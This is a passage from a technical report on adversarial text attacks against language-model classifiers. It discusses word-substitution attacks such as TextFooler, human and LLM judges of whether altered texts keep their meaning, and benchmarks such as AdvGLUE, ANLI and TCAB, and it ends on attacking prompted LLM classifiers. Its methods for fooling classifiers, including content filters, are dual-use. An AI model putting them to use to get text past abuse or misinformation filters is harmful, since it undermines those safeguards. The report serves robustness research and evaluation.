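Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, with thresholds based on human judgements. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

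TFAdjusted's sentence similarity threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's, because TFAdjusted also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) with a BERT encoder trained to judge similarity. Setting TextFooler's threshold to 0.98 while keeping USE therefore doesn't reproduce TFAdjusted.

With the new rules, the average meaning rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, and workers could identify altered MR sentences only 58.8% of the time. The success rate against BERT fell sharply. The last three columns of the table show the results when Morris and colleagues removed one of TFAdjusted's checks at a time.

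| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

Most of the fall comes from the word threshold. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even with the sentence check still set to 0.98. This suggests that the sentence check alone stops few attacks on long reviews. The grammar check makes almost no difference.

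The same experiments showed that TextFooler had beaten the genetic attack in Jin and colleagues' comparison because its constraints were looser. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on 1,000 MR texts under the same constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With TFAdjusted's stricter constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. The greedy search did need far fewer queries, averaging 27 under the stricter constraints compared with 4,432 for the genetic search.

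Invalid texts can also do harm when developers add them to a model's training data, because they may carry the wrong label. Morris and colleagues attacked the MR training set with TextFooler and TFAdjusted and added the altered texts to it. TextFooler produced 7,382 texts and TFAdjusted only 825. The TextFooler texts slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on clean reviews, while the TFAdjusted texts slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT measurably more robust on average across five random seeds.

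### Why the automatic checks miss bad edits

One reason altered texts lose their meaning is that most candidate replacements aren't synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word replacements that PWWS made in successful attacks on AG News. Only 20% were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, and 75% matched a different sense of it. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend" because "recommend" can mean advising somebody to do something, but that isn't its meaning in "I highly recommend it".

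The other sources of candidates did worse. Among 30 neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining words, about 27, were none of these. When BERT filled in a hidden word, an average of 0.08 of its 30 suggestions were right-sense synonyms and 0.06 were antonyms.

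These counts probably make the attacks look worse than they are. A program decided which sense each word had, and WordNet divides senses very finely. In the "recommend" example, the only approved replacement is "commend", which hardly reads better than "advocate". Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the unclassified words, some of which may be acceptable. Still, with so few real synonyms to choose from, the quality of the altered text depends heavily on the constraints.

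Chiang and Lee tested three of the usual constraints and found a different gap in each.

A **word similarity** threshold removes antonyms but little else. On a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.98 at separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms, 0.63 from wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43 from other forms of the same word. The last score is below guessing because "recommends" lies closer to "recommend" than a true synonym does. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of word form. TFAdjusted made such a change in the Philip Glass review near the start of this report, replacing "film" with "films".

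Grammar checking misses many of these changes. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. So when Morris and colleagues found that TFAdjusted adds no grammar errors, they showed only that it adds none that LanguageTool detects.

Similarity scores from sentence encoders depend more on how many words change than on what the new words mean. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) still gave the texts a similarity of roughly 0.8 or more to the originals. Replacing words with antonyms gave almost the same scores as replacing them with synonyms.

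*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) reports that USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity score of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 for "good" and "tasty". Both pairs would pass TextFooler's cosine threshold of about 0.88. The paper attributes the high score for opposites to training, because these encoders, like ordinary word embeddings, learn largely from context.

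Automatic scores for an attack can differ widely from human judgments. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or replaces them with a language model's suggestions. The attack did well against misinformation classifiers, but human judges found that only 7% of a sample of its texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on a model trained to resist such attacks, which may have required larger edits than an ordinary model would.

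### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

The largest study of human readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about texts altered by nine TextAttack recipes at their default settings. The attacks targeted DistilBERT models trained on IMDB, MR and Yelp. Each participant labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals as positive or negative and said whether a person or a computer had produced the wording. Participants later compared four more altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each kept its meaning.

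The table includes three attacks that this report hasn't yet described. IGA is another genetic attack, Kuleshov is a greedy synonym attack from 2018, and CLARE fills gaps with a language model as BAE does.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
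| Faster genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Readers agreed with the official label on 88.8% of the unaltered texts, which is a realistic ceiling for the altered ones. Agreement on TextFooler's texts is within three points of that ceiling. For BAE and CLARE, it is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which is unsurprising because their replacements fit the context but need not be synonyms. The readers' labels alone don't show whether these two attacks reversed the sentiment of many texts or just made it impossible to tell.

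A text can lose much of its meaning and keep its label, so TextFooler's 85.9% is consistent with its poor ratings for meaning, which were 2.47 out of 4 here and 3.28 out of 5 in Morris and colleagues' study. In one MR review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The phrase no longer makes sense, but a reader would still know whether the reviewer liked the film. Most reviews contain several clues to the verdict, and readers need only some of them. A text can also keep most of its meaning and lose its label, as with "hardly memorable", where the label depends on the word "hardly".

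The label is the more relevant test for judging a classifier's mistakes. A rough correction is to multiply an attack's success rate by the share of altered texts that keep their label. In TextAttack's reruns on MR, TextFooler fooled BERT on 88.7% of texts and BAE on 61.5%. Multiplying these rates by the attacks' label-keeping shares, 0.859 and 0.554, gives about 76% and 34%, so the gap between the attacks grows from 27 points to 42. These results are only illustrations, because the shares come from Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers, who judged attacks on a different model and on three datasets together.

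The study's design limits what the table can show. With nine attacks and five labelled texts per participant, each attack received only about 210 judgements, so the order of the top four could be chance. All the texts were at most 50 words long, and every task was sentiment classification. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts to cover light and heavy edits evenly, up to 40% of the words, rather than in the proportions the attacks produce. The amount of editing had no clear effect on validity, but heavier edits made texts less clear and more suspicious. Texts from a normal run with mostly light edits might therefore look more natural than these figures suggest.

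One of their conclusions needs checking. They report that readers were *less* likely to suspect a computer when they saw grammar errors. They also report that BERT-Attack had the fewest errors when readers saw its texts alone but the most when readers compared them with the originals, while CLARE showed the opposite pattern. The questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If the analysis counted "yes" as meaning that the text had errors, correcting this would remove both oddities, and readers would be more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

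### Does an attacker need natural text?

Some attackers don't care if a text looks strange. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share pirated documents. The readers know someone has altered the file to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can understand it. Singh and colleagues argue that in finance, law and medicine, testers may want the strongest possible attack even if its edits are unrealistic.

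This is a good defence of unnatural texts but not of invalid ones. A hateful post that gets past a filter because it is no longer hateful hasn't evaded the filter. Similarly, if a stress test shows that a model labels "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" as "negative", the tester has learned nothing about the model's weaknesses, however high the stakes. A clumsy sentence that still clearly praises the film would be a fair test.

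Naturalness matters more when the text has to persuade somebody. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an altered fake news story that fooled a detector, but few readers would believe it because it referred to "Donald Hobo". They recommend that researchers state which attacker they have in mind and choose tests that suit that attacker.

### What strict thresholds throw away

TFAdjusted's strict rules also reject fair edits. In one of Morris and colleagues' ten random examples, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's label flipped from negative to positive. The edit seems fair, but TFAdjusted found no permitted way to fool the model on that review. TFAdjusted's success rate of 5% to 15% therefore doesn't measure how often a fair edit exists.

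Herel and colleagues tried to estimate that share by attacking RoBERTa models and then asking people to filter the results. For each setting, five fluent English speakers compared up to 100 altered texts that fooled the model with their originals. An attack counted as a real success if the average score for similar meaning was at least 2.5 out of 4. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary success rate, followed by the estimated rate after human filtering. SPE is Herel and colleagues' own similarity measure.

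| Dataset | TextFooler with USE | TextFooler with SPE | TFAdjusted with SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 96.4% → 41.5% | 89.0% → 61.4% | 12.6% → 11.8% |
| Yelp | 90.5% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% | 8.2% → 4.5% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.6% → 45.9% | 10.8% → 9.8% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 68.3% → 30.7% | 11.7% → 9.1% |

Human filtering removed more than half of TextFooler's successes with USE on MR and more than nine tenths on Yelp. The loose attack still found more acceptable texts than the strict one on every dataset. Morris and colleagues concluded that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but the filtered rates suggest that models are less robust than that, at least on short texts.

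The two studies used different standards, though. Herel and colleagues asked about "similar meaning", the kind of wording that Morris and colleagues found too generous, and told people to ignore typos and grammar. That probably raises the filtered rates. But filtering afterwards can also underestimate how often a fair edit exists, because an attack stops at the first edit that flips the label. If people reject that edit, there may be a better one that the attack never tried.

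### A similarity measure trained on labels

SPE, short for Semantics-Preserving-Encoder, is meant to reject bad edits without also rejecting most of the good ones. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 small classifiers on labelled datasets and kept seven, including ones for film sentiment, Yelp ratings, emotions and sentence entailment. Each classifier $C_k$ turns a sentence $S$ into a vector, and SPE averages the seven:

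$$e(S) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} C_k(S)$$

An altered text passes if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original's. Good and bad reviews carry opposite labels in the training data, so the classifiers learn to place "good" and "bad" far apart. The similarity between "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" is 0.63 with SPE and 0.90 with USE.

But SPE scores "good" and "tasty" at 0.95, although "This movie is so tasty" reads oddly. It seems to measure agreement in sentiment more than agreement in meaning, which is close to what a validity check needs on a sentiment task. Using SPE also amounts to checking with a second classifier whether the label has changed, so the attack keeps edits that change the victim model's prediction but not the second classifier's. The largest gain over USE came on Yelp, which was also one of SPE's training tasks. SPE also helped on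 hate speech and offensive tweets, and none of its seven classifiers had trained on those tasks, so the benefit isn't limited to tasks seen in training. For a very different task, such as sorting news by topic, a user would need to check whether the same seven classifiers still work.

### Language models as judges

Human readers are expensive, and each run of an attack produces new texts for them to check, whereas a stored set such as AdvGLUE can be checked once and reused. Researchers have therefore started asking large language models to judge validity.

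*LBA* (2026) introduces an attack that needs only the target classifier's predicted label, and uses GPT-4o to label the texts altered by this attack and four similar ones. Ten volunteers also labelled 50 texts per attack on two datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the volunteers gave the original label.

| Attack | MR, GPT-4o | MR, people | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
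| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The averages never differ by more than about four points. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that GPT-4o can replace readers, because two judges can reach the same average while disagreeing about many individual texts. The judges also labelled different texts, and GPT-4o's came from attacks with a smaller query budget, which generally left heavier edits. Both judges found that about a third of the altered MR sentences lost their label, whereas GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered ones correctly.

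Two studies of attacks on text-generating models did compare judgements text by text. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two judges agree on 82% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.64.

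In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two people judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent in meaning to their originals. By kappa, the model agreed with each person (0.68 and 0.64) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.63). Because agreement between the two people was low, neither human nor model judgments can settle the borderline cases.

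*SECA* (2025) found similar agreement, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.63. Its language-model judge accepted every text that either person considered equivalent, but one person rejected 23% of the texts it accepted, and the other rejected 32%. Unlike strict thresholds, a filter like this keeps the good edits, but it also lets through many bad ones, so success rates that rely on it will still be too high.

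A language model used as a judge can also make the mistake the attack is designed to cause. In the *LBA* experiments, attacks on a GPT-4o variant changed its answer on 72% of MR sentences and 51% of Yelp reviews. If an edit made to fool BERT also fools the judge, the judge will report that the label has changed when a person would say it hasn't. This error makes an attack look worse than it is, the opposite of the leniency in *SECA*. To find out which error dominates for a particular classifier, a tester can have people label a random sample of the altered texts and compare their labels with the judge's, text by text.

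## How are fixed adversarial test sets made, and what do they measure?

AdvGLUE, the stored set of altered texts that crowd workers checked, is a harder version of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. Researchers from the University of Illinois, Zhejiang University and Microsoft released it in 2021. It covers five of GLUE's tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI, which appeared earlier in this report. In the other three, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and whether one passage entails another (RTE).

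### From GLUE to AdvGLUE

The creators started with GLUE's public development texts. They trained a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, then attacked all three with eight programs. Five of these work on single words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PSO, TextBugger and CompAttack, a gradient attack of their own that mixes typos with synonyms. The other three rewrite sentences. An altered text that fooled the model under attack then had to pass four checks:

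1. It also fools the other two models.
2. The attack changed no more than 15% of its words. (For rewritten sentences, the creators kept those with the highest BERTScore similarity to the original.)
3. At least four of five crowd workers give it the same label.
4. That label is the original one.

To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of a batch of 20 ordinary GLUE texts correctly.

Texts from AdvGLUE's other six sources did not go through these checks. Some of these sources add a distraction, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true", and the rest are sets of examples that people wrote or built from templates. AdvGLUE treated these texts as valid by definition or relied on checks by earlier projects. They make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test texts, or 35%. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PSO, which only replace whole words, supplied 1,251 texts, or 25%. The overall AdvGLUE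 score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles word replacement, and the scores for each attack are a better one.

Some odd texts passed all four checks. In one QQP example, PSO changed "influenced" to "infected", which gave "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?" This is still officially labeled as having the same meaning as a question about who has had the greatest influence on your life.

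*Adversarial GLUE* reports a human accuracy of 87% on the SST-2 texts, calculated by comparing one randomly chosen worker's label with the majority label. A text entered the set only if at least four of the five workers agreed on its label, so the expected accuracy can't be below 80%. The selection rule therefore largely guarantees the 87% figure, which shouldn't serve as a human baseline for a model's score.

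### Is 90% of attack output invalid?

For every 1,000 SST-2 sentences that the three models classified correctly, TextFooler found an altered version that fooled the model under attack for about 954. Only about 90 of those passed all four checks. The paper calls these figures the attack success rate (95.4%) and the curated attack success rate (9.0%), and combines them into a filter rate:

$$\text{filter rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{curated success rate}}{\text{success rate}} = 1 - \frac{8.97}{95.38} \approx 90.6\%$$

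Filter rates for most attacks were close to this or higher. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human readers, but readers never saw most of the rejected texts. The table breaks down the successful texts from the five word-level attacks, using averages from the paper's appendix. The last column is calculated from the others.

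| Task | Didn't fool all three models | Too many words changed | Readers rejected | Kept | Rejected, as a share of texts readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

The automatic checks removed 77% to 85% of the texts. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa fails the transfer check, though it may have kept its meaning. The 15% limit on changed words can also reject good edits, especially in short texts, since it allows only one changed word in an 11-word sentence. The 90% figure therefore includes texts that failed to transfer or had too many edits, as well as texts that lost their meaning.

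Readers rejected 53% to 71% of the texts they saw, which is 10% to 14% of all the successful texts. The higher range probably overstates how much of the raw output is invalid, because invalid texts are more likely to pass the transfer check. If an edit turns praise into criticism, any competent model will change its answer, so the text easily "fools" all three. An edit that preserves the meaning has to exploit a weakness that the models share, which is harder.

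The readers' standard was also strict enough to reject some ordinary texts. If each worker picks the official label with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four of five pick it is

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p)$$

The qualified workers correctly labeled 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 texts and 80.4% of unaltered MNLI texts. At those accuracy rates, the rule would reject about 9% of unaltered SST-2 texts and 25% of unaltered MNLI texts. These baselines are rough because workers' mistakes cluster on difficult texts, but they suggest that a substantial share of the MNLI rejections came from the difficulty of the task.

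How often readers reject adversarial texts also depends on the type of edit. On SST-2, readers rejected 63% of the texts they saw from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which mostly misspells words. A bad synonym can change what the sentence says, while a misspelled word usually remains recognisable.

### The 2021 scores

The table shows the 2021 scores of six models, each in its large version. The last two columns cover only the texts from TextFooler and from ANLI, a set of human-written examples.

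| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | TextFooler texts | ANLI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 22.8 |

These scores by themselves don't give failure rates for ordinary texts, because AdvGLUE leaves out every sentence for which the attacks found no acceptable edit. DeBERTa's score therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could fool it on 39% of ordinary texts. For the attacks that went through the checks, AdvGLUE contains only edits that had already fooled three models. In the earlier example, about 90 of the 1,000 SST-2 sentences ended up in AdvGLUE with TextFooler edits. If a new model gets half of those wrong, it fails on 45 of the original 1,000. An attack aimed at the new model might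 fool it on many more, so 45 isn't an estimate of its weakness either.

Part of the drop in scores from GLUE to AdvGLUE also comes from harder questions. AdvGLUE includes texts from ANLI, which are new examples with no easier originals in GLUE, and every model did far worse on them than on TextFooler's edits.

The results for robust training were weak. The paper describes two methods, SMART and FreeLB, as particularly helpful for RoBERTa, but FreeLB raised RoBERTa's average by only 0.3 points. SMART raised it by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. In Li and colleagues' tests with fresh TextFooler attacks, FreeLB had raised a BERT model's accuracy on news stories by 12.5 points. The two FreeLB results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different, but a developer's impression of FreeLB would depend heavily on which test they used.

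### Which models does the selection favour?

AdvGLUE's transfer check rejects texts that fool ELECTRA but not RoBERTa, but it can accept texts that fool BERT and the RoBERTa models even if ELECTRA classifies them correctly. This puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage, which is consistent with the 2021 scores. T5 scored a point lower than RoBERTa on GLUE but 6.6 points higher on AdvGLUE. BERT did worse than random guessing on every task, as one would expect if the creators had picked the texts for fooling BERT.

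AdvGLUE's creators responded to this concern by saying that their checks select weaknesses shared across different kinds of model. They pointed out that ELECTRA, which was not used in the selection, scored below RoBERTa. But ELECTRA's low average comes from two tasks. It scored 17% on MNLI and 23% on RTE, while RoBERTa scored 45% on both. The two models were level on SST-2, and ELECTRA was ahead on QNLI and QQP. RTE has only two possible answers, so ELECTRA's 23% is far below what random guessing would score. A strong bias could cause that, but so could a simple error such as swapped labels. ELECTRA's lower average is therefore weak evidence that the selection was fair.

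In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of selection without altering any texts. They used one model's internal representations to find and remove the easy examples from four ordinary test sets, including SNLI and MNLI, then scored 18 models on the remaining examples. They repeated this with each of the 18 as the selecting model.

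Stronger selecting models produced test sets that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the texts selected with the strongest DeBERTa model. Models built on the same pretrained base as the selecting model did especially badly. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of selecting model. On SNLI and MNLI, this was partly because the scores were so close that a few texts could decide the order.

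Phang and colleagues also found that human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining texts. AdvGLUE's four-out-of-five rule protects it from this problem, but not from the bias against BERT and RoBERTa.

### ANLI: people write the hard examples

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI by having crowd workers attack a model. The task is the same as in MNLI. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt the worker saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then labelled each sentence that had fooled the model, and a third broke any tie.

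One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neither following from the passage nor conflicting with it.

There were three rounds, each against a stronger model that had trained on the examples from earlier rounds.

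| Round | Model to fool | Share of attempts that fooled it and passed the human check | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 1,000 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, retrained | 8.6% | 1,200 |

The third round also used news, fiction and other new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, the share fell to 6.9%.

The results show the selection bias clearly. BERT scored exactly 0% on the first test set because that set contains only examples this model got wrong. On the second round's test set, the RoBERTa model used in that round scored 19.3%, while a BERT model that had trained on the first round's examples scored 32.6%, about the 33% expected from random guessing. RoBERTa scored lower because the workers had looked for its mistakes, even though it was the better model on ordinary MNLI texts, by 90.9% to 86.3%.

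ANLI also measures something different from robustness to small edits. An expert annotator found that 58% of a sample of its examples needed reasoning or outside facts, and 27% involved numbers or quantities. A model could do poorly on these examples even if replacing a word with a synonym didn't change its predictions.

Nie and colleagues expected any fixed test set to become outdated, so they proposed collecting a new round of questions whenever models did well on the latest one. However, scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable.

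### TCAB: a collection without a filter

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) built a much larger collection, *TCAB*. They ran twelve attacks from TextAttack and OpenAttack on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models and stored all 1.5 million successes. The six datasets cover sentiment and abusive comments, and each attack could make up to 500 queries per text.

The collection is meant to help people identify attacks. Given a text, a program must detect whether an attack has altered it and, if so, which one. The best baseline programs distinguished altered from unaltered texts with 91.7% accuracy on average. They identified the right attack, or the absence of one, 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, so standard attacks evidently leave recognisable traces.

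The labels in this large collection aren't reliable enough for it to also be used as a robustness test. When crowd workers rated 5,581 of the altered texts, the original label still fit 81% of the abuse texts but only 51% of the sentiment texts. A neutral rating on a positive or negative text counted as a mismatch. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", but the stored label is still negative. A model that agreed with the human readers every time would score only about 51% on the SST-2 part of the collection.

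TCAB also allows a comparison of the two attack libraries, because Asthana and colleagues ran both versions of TextBugger on the same victim models with the same query limit. On SST-2 the versions did about equally well, succeeding on 68% of texts in TextAttack and 65% in OpenAttack. On IMDB the rates were 57% in TextAttack and 79% in OpenAttack. The OpenAttack version attacked roughly three times as many IMDB texts, so the samples differed, but chance alone should not produce a 22-point gap in samples this large. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two versions of the attack.

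### Who still uses AdvGLUE?

Researchers still use AdvGLUE's texts, but its leaderboard appears to be dormant. As of October 2025, the AdvGLUE website listed twelve models, ten of which the benchmark's creators had entered in August 2021. The newest entry, from July 2022, ranked first with 65.5%. The site still had a call for developers to submit their models for scoring on a hidden test set, but according to its news section, the full test set was released with annotations on 25 January 2024.

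Most of the recent work involves large language models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluates more than 120 models and uses AdvGLUE and a successor, AdvGLUE++, to test adversarial robustness. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses AdvGLUE's SST-2 texts.

A paper that reports an AdvGLUE score should say which split it used. The copy described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Adversarial GLUE*, which many users will find first, contains only the small development split. That split has 148 SST-2 texts, while the test set has 1,420. For a model that scores 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way on the development texts and 2.5 on the test texts, so a five-point lead on the development texts could easily be luck.

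### Fixed sets or fresh attacks?

Testing a model on a fixed set takes far fewer queries than attacking it afresh. Scoring it on all of AdvGLUE's test texts takes 4,978 queries. Attacking the same number of texts afresh would take more than 800,000, at the 166 queries per text that TextFooler averaged on short film reviews. Stored texts also remove the differences in library version, query budget and constraints that make fresh attacks hard to compare. Where people have checked the labels, a wrong answer is much more likely to be a real mistake by the model.

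The main drawback of a fixed set is that it isn't tailored to a new model's weaknesses, so even a new random seed can make BERT look more robust, as in Si and colleagues' experiment. AdvGLUE's transfer check reduces the effect of the seed. The BERT model in the 2021 table came from a different training run than the one used to select the texts, and it still scored only 33% on the SST-2 part. The check can't reduce the effect of a different model design or different training data. A newer model that scores well may be more robust, or it may just make different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa.

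Published test sets can also end up in training data. AdvGLUE's test texts and answers have been available to download since January 2024, and the GLUE sentences behind many of them were public well before that. If a model was trained on web pages collected since then, its training data may include both. A high score could then partly reflect memorization, and how much can't be determined from the score alone. Fresh attacks largely avoid this because they generate new altered texts for each model, although the model's training data may still include the originals.

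For these reasons, fixed sets work best as a quick first test and a common reference point, while any claim that a model is robust should be tested with fresh attacks. A good score on AdvGLUE is only weak evidence that a model unlike BERT or RoBERTa is robust, but a bad score is more informative, provided that the model can classify the original texts.

A tester can check whether an edit caused a model's mistake by scoring the model on both the original text and the altered one. The version of AdvGLUE's development set released in March 2023 allows this because it includes the original texts, and it also names the attack behind each altered one. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which uses AdvGLUE++, makes a similar comparison by subtracting accuracy on the altered texts from accuracy on the clean ones. This subtraction can hide some of the mistakes the edits cause. If edits to 100 texts turn 20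 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only 15 points. Counting the answers that changed from right to wrong gives all 20 mistakes.

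## Can large language models used as classifiers be tested in the same way?

It depends on how the language model becomes a classifier. One way is to replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each category, then fine-tune the model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this with models of up to 14 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The resulting classifier works like a very large BERT, so the standard attacks run on it unchanged.

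The other way to use a large language model as a classifier is to prompt it with an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word", followed by the text. This needs no training data, but the model replies in text, often without a score, and the reply may not name either category.

### Getting a label and a score from a reply

A tester needs a parser, which is code that finds the category in the model's reply. "Mixed, leaning positive" is harder to parse than "Positive". If the parser counts every unclear reply as a mistake, an edit that only makes the reply less definite will count as a successful attack, so it is safer to report unclear replies separately. *LBA* limited replies to 15 tokens, which leaves little room for hedged answers.

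The prompt is also part of the victim model. A different instruction can change the model's accuracy and its weaknesses, so the tester should keep the prompt fixed during an attack and publish it with the results.

A model's replies to the same text can also vary by chance. Suppose a model labels a review correctly 99% of the time, and an attack tries 50 edits that don't change that rate. The chance of at least one wrong reply is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the attack would count a wrong reply as a success. Lowering the model's temperature setting reduces this randomness (the *LBA* tests used 0.1 for their two open models). Sending each successful text to the model several more times would catch most of the remaining false successes.

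Missing scores are a bigger problem for attacks like TextFooler, which rank words by their effect on the score. If the model returns only a label, deleting one word usually changes nothing, and nearly every word gets an importance of zero. A tester can look for a substitute signal:

- **Token probabilities.** Some services report how likely the model was to write each word. If "positive" has a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.20, the score for positive is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.
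- **Repeated sampling.** If the model answers "positive" in 18 of 20 tries, the estimated probability is 90%. But the standard error is about 7 points, too large to detect most small drops, and each score costs 20 queries.
- **Stated confidence.** The tester can ask the model how sure it is. The stated number may not move when the underlying probability changes slightly.

Some tests also need a new goal function. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to language models that review scientific papers and predict their scores. For such a test, the tester must decide how large a score change counts as a success.

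### What the queries cost

In Yoo and colleagues' tests, one greedy attack averaged 344 queries per Yelp review, so attacking 1,000 reviews would take 344,000 calls. At roughly 250 tokens per call, including a short instruction, that is 86 million tokens, or $86 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. PSO averaged 62,346 queries per review on the same task, which would cost about $15,600 for 1,000 reviews.

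Running a model with downloadable weights avoids these fees and gives the tester access to the scores. This is probably why most of the studies below use open models. Their results may not apply to the closed models that many companies use.

### Attacking with labels alone

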